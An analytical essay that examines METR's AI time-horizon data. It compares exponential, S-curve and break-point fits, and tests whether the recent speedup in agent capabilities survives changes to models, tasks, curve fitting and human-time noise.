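Here b is the capability of the underlying language model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and k is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for all others. Both b and r follow S-curves. Ge and colleagues fitted this formula to the agents' successes and failures, which put the inflection point for the underlying models in November 2024, shortly after o1-preview, and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, the gains from larger models and more data were running out just as reasoning became the main source of progress, and the gains from reasoning will also run out unless another breakthrough follows.

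They also tried exponentials and flexible curves (splines) for b and r. The table shows each version's mean squared error and its square root, which is roughly the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
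| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These numbers do not show that the S-curve is right. Ge and colleagues scored every curve on the same models they had fitted it to, and most of their curves have more parameters than METR's. The single S-curve was also fitted by minimising the error in the table, while METR's exponential minimises a different one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and present their result as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal. A later version for the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast.

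The paper also proves that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until the last inflection point and then levels off. Successive technologies can therefore produce what looks like one long exponential. But each S-curve's percentage growth rate only falls, so the growth rate of their product only falls too, and the proof does not explain why growth sped up in 2024. In the fitted model, the extra growth comes from k, which adds the reasoning term only for reasoning models.

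METR rejects logistic (S-curve) fits because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so if the data cover only that part, tiny changes in them can shift the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, including the one implied by the June 2025 inflection point. But it isn't evidence against a ceiling, and Ge and colleagues can argue that growth could level off soon without knowing exactly where the ceiling is.

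### What each view predicts

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four shapes to METR's newer results: a straight line on the log scale, two accelerating curves and a saturating one. All four described the data about equally well, so the existing horizons do little to show which is right. The straight line had a doubling time of 4.3 months and reached a horizon of one month in September 2028. The accelerating curves reached it eight to ten months earlier, and reached a horizon of 125 years more than two years before the straight line did. The saturating curve almost never reached either horizon.

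Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the straight line and a slightly accelerating curve would probably fit best if the analysis included data back to 2019. When the reanalysis added the earlier models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the longer record had a visible kink that none of the smooth curves could easily fit. The analysis did not test a line with a break near o1, the shape most relevant to reasoning models. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves included such shapes, and a single straight line predicted later horizons less well.

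Past data can't distinguish between the views, so the next table compares their predictions, starting each from a horizon of five hours at the end of 2025. For the temporary burst, the doubling time starts at 3.5 months and growth slows evenly to the old rate over 2026. For the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| View | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
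|---|---|---|
| One trend, doubling every 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| Temporary burst | 30 hours | 97 hours |
| Lasting switch to 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Accelerating curve | 52 hours | about 2,100 hours |
| S-curve | Levelling off | Little further growth |

After one year, the first four predictions differ by only about a factor of three, which is less than the full width of METR's usual interval for a single model. Results from 2026 could therefore be strong evidence against an S-curve, but it would be hard to use them to tell a burst from a lasting switch. After two years, the predictions differ by a factor of nearly 40. Measuring the difference will also be difficult, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its TH1.1 tasks, and even the slowest of the four predictions passes 16 hours soon after the end of 2026.

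### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about how much can be concluded from a few models. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled about every eight months between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Ending the calculation instead at Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as Codex-Max, gives four and a half months. Readers who trust the eight-month figure will see a jump at o3 and then a return to the old trend, while those who trust the shorter one will see fast growth throughout.

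The tasks themselves could also create a speedup. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI agents. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models' horizons crossed most of this range between GPT-4 and o1, so part of the rapid growth in 2024 may come from the tasks. That can't explain the growth after o1, when horizons were already longer than 30 minutes. For those later models, the concern is that most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated human times. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

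People who expect a burst or an S-curve also attribute the speedup to reasoning models, but they think the method has limited room to grow. Lifland argues that longer horizons by themselves make further doublings easier, so progress could speed up without a new method. If progress has followed a single trend, there is no speedup to explain.

The speedup may not extend beyond work that a machine can check. The ECI also sped up, but benchmarks may all be biased towards such work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

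The views differ most over whether fast growth will last, which is harder to test if AI is also speeding up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from a METR estimate that by November 2026 AI's contribution to research was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. If so, growth could stay fast even after the gains from reinforcement learning had faded. Fast growth in 2026 would then be evidence against a return to seven-month doublings, but it would not show that reasoning models had permanently changed the rate.

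## How many data points support the speedup

All the views above rely on data from a small number of models. METR had TH1 horizons for 33 models by January 2026, but it fits its trend only to frontier models, and just 12 of those came out in 2024 or 2025.

### The models in each window

When METR suggested in March 2025 that growth might have sped up, it had data on six frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, three of which were reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). An early fit to 2024 models alone had given a doubling time of about three months, but METR thought no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. Partly for that reason, it then wrote the very short tasks in TH1 to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well, which extended the baseline to six years.

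By January 2026, METR counted 17 frontier models in TH1 and 11 in TH1.1. Their release dates give the number in each window:

| Fit | Frontier models | Reasoning models among them |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 remark, from 2024 | 6 | 3 |
| TH1 since 2023 | 14 | 9 |
| TH1 since 2024 | 12 | 9 |
| TH1.1 since 2023 | 11 | 6 |
| TH1.1 since 2024 | 9 | 6 |

The next table lists the models released since 2024. The release dates match those in *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's TH1 data. A dash means METR had not retested the model on TH1.1 by January 2026.

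| Model | Released | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9 | 6 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 19 | 11 | No |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 | 19 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 October 2024 | 30 | 20 | No |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 41 | 38 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56 | 60 | Yes |
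| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 | 121 | Yes |
| Grok 4 (from xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 109 | – | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 114 | – | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 | 214 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 | – | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 | 320 | Yes |

The list is slightly arbitrary in borderline cases. Claude Opus 4.1 held the TH1 record for two days, by a margin of five minutes, and Ge and colleagues leave it out of their list of frontier models. The reasoning label is also less clear for Claude models, which users can run with or without long reasoning. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 by their "thinking" settings.

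*METR time horizons now 10x year* treats TH1.1 as confirmation of a speedup that six data points had only suggested. But those same six models make up two-thirds of the models since 2024 in the TH1.1 fit, and the only new ones are o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. TH1.1 also keeps 155 of the 170 original tasks.

The six new models in TH1 allow a small test. A line through the first six models in the table has a doubling time of 120 days. The next table extends that line and compares it with 212-day doublings starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All horizons are in minutes.

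| Model | 120-day line | 212-day doublings | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81 | 66 | 94 |
| Grok 4 | 132 | 87 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 154 | 95 | 114 |
| GPT-5 | 156 | 96 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 284 | 135 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 | 137 | 289 |

All six models had longer horizons than the slower path predicted, and the steep line matched Claude Opus 4.5's horizon almost exactly. However, the test favours fast growth, because a model has to set a record to appear in the table. A model with an 87-minute horizon in July 2025 would have been exactly on the slower path, but it would not have counted as a frontier model, because o3 had already reached 94 minutes.

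The published figures for models since 2024 are also hard to reproduce. Fitting a least-squares line to all the listed frontier models since 2023 gives almost exactly METR's doubling times for that period (165 days for TH1 and 130 for TH1.1). For models since 2024, the same method gives 132 days (4.3 months) for TH1 and 96 days (3.2 months) for TH1.1, whereas METR reported 109 and 89 days. METR does not name the models it used for those two figures, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

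### What METR's intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing data. For each sample, METR randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. Some are drawn several times and others not at all. METR recalculates the result for each of 10,000 samples, and the interval spans the middle 95% of those results.

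The interval therefore shows how much the doubling time might change if METR had used an entirely different set of similar tasks. Every sample contains the same models with the same release dates, so the interval doesn't account for how the result might have changed if companies had released different models. For example, if o3 was unusually good for its time, it remains so in all 10,000 samples.

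METR's TH1.1 interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes seven months (213 days). This is good evidence that an unlucky draw of tasks did not produce the whole speedup, but weaker evidence about the underlying pace of AI progress, because the estimate also depends on which models came out.

METR resampled models in its March 2025 paper as part of a forecast of when agents would reach a one-month horizon. Most of the uncertainty in that forecast came from tasks and attempts. But that result was based on 11 models over six years, and a few unusual releases matter much more in an 18-month window.

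*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time in its straight-line fit to the TH1.1 data. This interval also excludes a doubling time of seven months, but the author warns that it is too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as known exactly.

The intervals do not cover mistakes in the analysis either. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Both errors made growth look faster. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20% but has little effect on the slope. If only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by 20%, the TH1.1 doubling time since 2024 would rise from 96 days to about 100.

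Fitting the success curves differently also changes individual horizons much more than it changes the trend. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced METR's S-shaped curve with one that only has to fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon dropped to 1.8 hours, about half of METR's figure, while o1-preview's rose from 19 minutes to 47. The doubling time across 18 models rose from 121 to 130 days. Those 18 include models that set no record, so the fast growth since 2023 does not depend on counting only record-setters.

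### Scatter between models

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope takes account of the scatter between models. If s is the typical distance of the points from the line, measured in doublings, the standard error of the slope is

s / √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

where dᵢ is each model's release date and d̄ is the average date. The denominator grows as the dates spread out, so a longer record helps more than a denser one.

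Suppose eight models are released at even intervals over 20 months, and the fitted doubling time is four months, or 0.25 doublings a month. The square root in the formula is 18.5. If the points scatter by 0.4 doublings (a factor of 1.3 in the horizon), the standard error is 0.022 doublings a month. With eight points, the 95% range extends 2.45 standard errors either side, from 0.197 to 0.303 doublings a month, which is a doubling time of 3.3 to 5.1 months. If the scatter is 0.8 doublings (a factor of 1.7), the range for the doubling time is 2.8 to 6.9 months, which almost reaches the old trend.

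Extending the period from 20 to 40 months would halve the standard error, while doubling the number of models within the original 20 months would reduce it by only about a quarter.

The next table applies the same formula to METR's data, using its published horizons to the nearest minute. It includes the models since 2024, for which METR gave no interval.

| Models in the fit | Number | Doubling time (days) | Scatter (doublings) | 95% range (days) |
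|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 since 2023 | 14 | 165 | 0.46 | 143–197 |
| TH1.1 since 2023 | 11 | 130 | 0.74 | 105–173 |
| TH1 since 2024 | 12 | 132 | 0.27 | 117–150 |
| TH1.1 since 2024 | 9 | 96 | 0.31 | 85–111 |

All four ranges exclude 213 days, so scatter between models is not enough to explain the steeper slope. The recent models lie close to a line, which makes the small number of models a less serious problem.

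These ranges are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, but they aren't, because the models were tested on the same tasks. Counting only record-setters also understates the scatter, since a model that scores low by chance often drops off the list.

The larger scatter since 2023 comes mostly from a bend in the data. In TH1.1, GPT-4 is well above the fitted line in March 2023, the next five models are below it, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are almost exactly on it, and the last three are above it. A straight line fits the data since 2024 well but the data since 2023 badly. This suggests that growth sped up somewhere in between, but it doesn't show that reasoning models were responsible.

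### How a jump can pass for a faster slope

A one-off jump can produce a steep fitted line even if the underlying rate never changes. Suppose horizons double every seven months throughout a 24-month window, except that they triple overnight in the middle. Tripling adds 1.58 doublings. A jump of J doublings raises the least-squares slope by

6p(1 − p)J / L

where L is the length of the window and p is the fraction of it that comes before the jump. This assumes that models come out evenly through the window. Here p is one half, so the jump adds 1.5 × 1.58 / 24, or 0.099 doublings a month, to the true rate of 0.143. The total is 0.242, which an analyst would report as a doubling time of 4.1 months.

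The fit would not look obviously wrong either. The points would scatter around the line by about 0.4 doublings, slightly more than METR's models since 2024 do. The errors would follow a pattern, with points too low just before the jump, too high just after it and too low again at the end, but a pattern like that is hard to recognise in nine points.

A longer record would distinguish a one-time jump in time horizons from a lasting change in their growth rate. If there was only a jump, extending the window to 36 months from the same starting date would lengthen the fitted doubling time to 5.0 months, and extending it to 48 months would lengthen it to 5.6. If the growth rate changed lastingly, the fitted doubling time would stay near four months or keep shortening as the older models lost influence. A more direct test is to fit only the models released after the suspected jump. Their doubling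 time would still be seven months if there was only a jump, but near four months if the growth rate changed.

METR's data can already be used to test whether reasoning models brought only a one-time jump, starting with o1-preview. Time horizons doubled every 105 days across the six reasoning models in TH1.1 (95% range 85 to 137) and every 137 days across the nine in TH1 (115 to 169). If there had been only a jump, they would have kept doubling about every 200 days. Epoch AI similarly needed both a jump and a steeper line to describe reasoning models.

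Greenblatt's suggestion of a one-off jump at o3 is much harder to rule out, and the data were still compatible with it at the end of 2025. The six TH1 models from o3 onwards have a doubling time of 161 days, but the range of 94 to 565 days includes both four months and seven. The three TH1.1 models from o3 onwards have a doubling time of 158 days.

The slope formula also shows how long it would take to settle the question. Suppose a new frontier model appears every three months, the true doubling time is four months, and the scatter is 0.4 doublings. After one year, five models give a range of 2.6 to 8.6 months for the doubling time, which includes the old trend. After 18 months, seven models give a range of 3.2 to 5.4 months, which excludes it. If the jump came at o3, those 18 months end in October 2026.

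### Choosing the window

The estimated doubling time can depend as much on where the window starts as on what happened within it. The next table shows the results of fitting a line to the TH1.1 frontier models from January 2026, starting with a different model each time.

| First model in the fit | Models | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 11 | 130 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 10 | 104 |
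| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9 | 96 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 7 | 100 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 5 | 112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 4 | 120 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 3 | 158 |

Leaving out one model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, shortens the doubling time by 26 days. Models at either end of the window have the most influence on the slope, and this one came out eight months before the next. METR estimates its horizon at 3.5 minutes, but with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Varying only that horizon within the interval gives a doubling time since 2023 of 118 to 143 days.

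The fit is steepest when it begins in May 2024, after more than a year in which horizons had barely grown. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and 3.6 in November, according to TH1.1. A fit that starts at the end of a flat stretch includes the catch-up but not the delay before it. Even so, none of the starting points gives a doubling time of seven months. METR also used "since 2024" from the beginning, and a calendar boundary is less suspicious than a date chosen because it makes the fit steep.

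Choosing a break date raises the same difficulty. TH1 has 17 frontier models, so a break with at least three models on each side can go in 12 places. The best of the 12 will always fit the data better than a typical one, even if growth never changed. This is one reason Ho and colleagues' method found so many false accelerations in simulated data.

Analysts have also put the break in METR's horizons at different dates. Epoch AI placed it in October 2024. Korenblit fitted a broken line in a reply to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and found a break in early 2024, before any reasoning model came out, with the slope rising nearly eightfold from 0.41 to 3.14. But the broken line predicted the data only slightly better than a straight one, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

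Setting the break at o1-preview's release avoids this search, because the date comes from the hypothesis instead of the horizons. With TH1, the doubling time is 223 days for the seven earlier frontier models and 136 days for the ten from o1-preview onwards. With TH1.1, using TH1 horizons for the three oldest models, it falls from 252 days to 100. The change is large in both cases, although a break a few months earlier would fit about as well. The three non-reasoning models in the window also improved quickly. In TH1.1, horizons rose from 6 minutes for GPT-4o to 20 minutes for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in just over five months, a doubling every 93 days. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in their results suggests that fast growth depended on reasoning models.

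### Release timing and shared errors

Frontier models are released at uneven intervals. Six of the nine TH1.1 models since 2024 came out in the first half of the period, between May 2024 and February 2025. Ordinary least squares gives every model the same weight, so a period with many models affects the fitted trend more than an equally long period with few. METR's choice of models also affects the spacing, and METR warns that it sometimes skips releases and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

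Filling in a value for each day between records, as Epoch AI did, gives every month equal weight. This leaves the doubling time at 96 days for METR's nine models since 2024 and shortens it from 130 days to 127 for the 11 since 2023. The uneven timing of records therefore explains almost none of the speedup. The several hundred daily values add no evidence, because they come from the same nine or 11 measured models.

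Epoch AI's other check left out one of the nine models at a time. The doubling time ranged from 88 days (without Claude Opus 4.5) to 100 days (without GPT-4o), so no single model produces the steep slope. But this check cannot reveal a problem that affects several models at once. Epoch AI also began forecasting with very little data, requiring only four or five points before fitting its curves.

METR's horizon estimates share errors because all the models attempt the same tasks. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the slope, but the slope becomes steeper if only the tasks that determine recent models' horizons are unusually easy. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that frontier models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks. Quirks in a few of those tasks could have raised every 2025 model's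 horizon together, without adding visible scatter.

The error would have to be very large to remove the speedup by itself. If the TH1.1 horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all twice their true length, the doubling time since 2024 would be 125 days instead of 96. All four horizons would have to be about five times their true length to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

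## How the choice of tasks affects the measured speedup

When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, it retested 14 models that it had already measured. Apart from some luck in the new runs, their horizons could change only because the tasks and the testing software had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If a reasonable revision can make progress look that much faster, part of the measured speedup may come from the tasks METR picked, the curve it fitted, its treatment of cheating or the human times it recorded.

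### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR built the 228 tasks of TH1.1 by adding 73 to the original 170, removing 15 and revising 53. All the new tasks were HCAST problems that had passed METR's quality checks since the first paper. The tasks it removed or revised mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that an agent could exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

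The revision widened the gap between the time horizons of weak and strong models. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of the November 2023 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The horizons of stronger models rose by 55% for GPT-5, 29% for o3 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Two endpoints are enough to show the effect. The first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart, so the doubling times between them are

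986 / log₂(289 / 5.4) ≈ 172 days with TH1

986 / log₂(320 / 3.5) ≈ 151 days with TH1.1

Most of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower starting point, which adds 0.63 doublings. Claude Opus 4.5's higher horizon adds 0.15.

The same is true of the full fit. METR cautioned that its TH1 and TH1.1 trends cover slightly different sets of models, but this doesn't matter here. For the 11 frontier models in TH1.1, the fitted doubling time is 164 days using their TH1 horizons and 130 days using their TH1.1 horizons. Replacing only the two GPT-4 values with their new estimates cuts the 164 days to 142. So the stronger speedup in TH1.1 comes more from lower estimates for GPT-4 than from higher estimates for the reasoning models.

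This also explains why the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. GPT-4 came out in the middle of the record, so its lower revised value barely changes the slope of a line fitted to the data from 2019 to 2025. But it makes growth look slower before GPT-4 and faster afterwards.

Some of the change came from the testing software rather than the tasks, because METR also moved from Vivaria, its in-house system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o's horizon dropped from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's dropped from 94 minutes to 78. METR found that both models scored significantly better with Vivaria. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon dropped only from 289 minutes to 270. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the new software alone shortens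 the doubling time from 113 days to 102. METR considers the software's overall share of the change small, and on the new tasks the two systems gave nearly the same horizons for the three models it compared. However, changing a weak model's horizon by a few minutes can affect the slope as much as changing a strong model's by several hours.

METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, because it never had a strict rule for choosing tasks. If so, 165 and 131 days are the doubling times for two overlapping samples of software work, and neither is the true figure. Both are shorter than seven months.

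The very short tasks that METR wrote for the oldest models don't seem to have made the seven-month baseline artificially slow. When METR left those tasks out in its March 2025 paper and fitted only the models from 2023 to 2025, growth stayed within 11% of the long-run rate. A revised version of the paper, which included o3, put growth on the remaining tasks about 20% above the long-run rate. However, this check also found a much smaller speedup than the later fits did.

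### A range where longer tasks are not harder

A horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI agents. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time people need doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

They began with a version of METR's formula in which every model has the same slope:

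log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time and α is the model's ability. They then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f can be any smooth curve that never falls, and fitted a single f to the data from all the models. If METR's assumption is right, the fitted f should be a straight line.

Their fuller version is based on item response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests. It gives each task a hidden difficulty, inferred from which models pass and fail it. The function f predicts this difficulty from human time, but two tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family tend to deviate from the prediction in the same direction. The formula also accounts for repeated attempts not being independent. When a model tried the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in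 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility improved predictions by fitting each version to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both new versions had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement was concentrated in six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from noise.

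The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in that range can lengthen a horizon a lot.

Suppose, for example, that an agent completes 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. Its success rate crosses 50% at about eight minutes, so that is its horizon. If another agent does three percentage points better at every length, it completes 51% of 30-minute tasks. That small improvement roughly quadruples the horizon, to more than 30 minutes.

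In TH1.1, GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview fall in this range, and o1 was the first frontier model to leave it. The horizon doubled every 77 days from GPT-4o to o1, and every 115 days from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, outside the flat range. This looks like good evidence that the tasks inflated the measured growth of 2024, and that the real doubling time was closer to 115 days.

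However, the slowest growth also happened in the flat range. The horizon rose only from 3.5 to 6 minutes in the 14 months between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If small improvements automatically produced large jumps in that range, the horizons of the 2023 models should have jumped too.

The flat range has little influence on METR's horizons because METR's straight-line formula uses a model's results on every task, from seconds to many hours long. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability, α, without converting it into minutes, and stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The two sets of points were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996, and METR's horizons were visibly closer to these abilities than to the horizons Nguyen and Fithian calculated with the flat range included.

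METR's chart is thus better read as a chart of ability, labeled in minutes. The labels between two and 30 minutes are unreliable, but the flat range does not inflate the slope as it first seems to. Stretching a scale multiplies every slope by the same factor, so if the line is twice as steep after 2024 on METR's chart, it is about twice as steep in ability. The rise from GPT-4o to o1 reflects a real improvement across the whole task collection. But because of the flat range, a rise from six minutes to 38 doesn't reliably mean that a model can now do jobs six times as long.

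Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks may contain further flat or steep stretches. This is a risk for any extension of the chart, including the TH2 tasks that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

### METR's check of its own curve

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depended on choices in the analysis. METR had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty for steepness (a form of regularization) that made the curves too shallow. A shallower curve has to cross 50% further from the middle of the task range to match the same overall success rate, so weak models' horizons had come out too short and strong models' too long.

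A similar distortion remains after the correction, because METR's S-shaped curve assigns almost no probability to a strong model failing a very easy task. Real models occasionally do fail such tasks, and the fit can match those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which again raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was just under 12 hours. It changed the data so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. METR also tried about a dozen other curves, some with more room for careless failures and some with no fixed shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

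METR checked whether models did better on tasks they might have seen in training. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench problems in TH1.1. Removing the public tasks changed most 50% horizons by 5–10%, in either direction, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from the RE-Bench problems. On one of them, which involves training a small chat model, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems, and that a handful of tasks can move a horizon this far.

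The check can detect whether a model has memorised answers, but not whether it was trained on similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topic of every task is public, so a company could train on such problems, even by accident, without ever seeing METR's versions.

The fourth problem is that the human times are noisy, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this noise. METR estimated that 80% of human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose times are too long by chance, just as the top scorers on an exam include many who were lucky. This inflates the measured horizons of models near the long end of the range of task lengths.

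METR estimated the size of the effect in two ways. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10–15%. The other method adds extra noise, measures how much the horizons rise, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, it suggested that removing the noise would lower the horizon by 25–40%, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. On this estimate, noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

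All four corrections lower the newest models' time horizons and change older models' horizons less, so they lengthen the doubling time. The table shows how much longer it gets if only Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changes. The starting points are GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o at 6 minutes.

| Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | Doubling time from GPT-4, March 2023 (days) | Doubling time from GPT-4o, May 2024 (days) |
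|---|---|---|
| 11 h 59 min (METR's corrected estimate) | 138 | 92 |
| 9 h (no failures on tasks under 15 minutes) | 146 | 98 |
| 7 h 38 min (adjusted for noise) | 151 | 101 |
| 7 h 11 min (private tasks only) | 153 | 103 |
| 5 h 9 min (lowest of METR's combined adjustments) | 164 | 111 |

The last row combines private tasks, a noise adjustment and a curve that allows for careless failures. Together they cut the model's horizon by more than half. This removes 1.2 of the nearly seven doublings since GPT-4o, so the doubling time over that period is still less than four months. Each calculation uses only two data points and depends heavily on the models chosen, but cutting the last horizon by a given proportion removes the same number of doublings whichever models are compared.

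METR thinks these choices matter less than which tasks are in the collection. When it made other reasonable choices, its estimates generally stayed within its existing confidence intervals.

### The trend at 80% reliability

If the faster growth is real, it should also appear in the 80% horizon. Since 2019, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, and METR calls their trends "very similar". In 2025 alone, however, their growth rates differed.

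On the TH1 tasks, the 80% horizon rose only from around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Its doubling time was about 245 days, slower than the long-run trend, while the 50% horizon doubled every 165 days between the same two models. Claude Opus 4.5 then set a clear record for the 50% horizon at 289 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At the end of 2025, the 80% results alone showed no speedup that year.

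There are good reasons to distrust that chart, though. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon instead of measuring it separately, so the result depends on tasks of every length. In its January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR acknowledged that a model that gets better at very long tasks, where it succeeds a fifth of the time, can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Those successes make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 80% at a shorter length. Claude Opus 4.5 had the pattern this would produce, with a large gain at 50% and a small loss at 80%.

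The problems described in METR's March note also affect the 80% horizon. The penalty for steepness lowered it for nearly all models, and careless failures on easy tasks and noise in the human times lower it too. With the penalty removed, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, which implies a doubling every 156 days, compared with every 97 days for the 50% horizon. This comparison makes growth at 80% look faster than it was, because the 15 minutes come from the older tasks and the uncorrected fit. Even so, the 80% horizon also seems to have grown faster than its old rate of one doubling every 213 days, though by a smaller margin than the 50% horizon.

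Whether that difference in pace is real depends on the slopes. The ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so it changes only if the slope, β, changes. The ratio was about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, which would mean that newer models are less consistent on tasks well within their reach. But when METR gave every model the same slope, the curve predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope did better than separate ones on 11 of their 12 measures. A shared slope keeps the ratio constant, so the two horizons must double at the same rate. Because the shared slope is an assumption, this doesn't prove that the speedup is equally large at 80%. But the apparent lag depends on differences in slope that METR's data are too noisy to estimate reliably.

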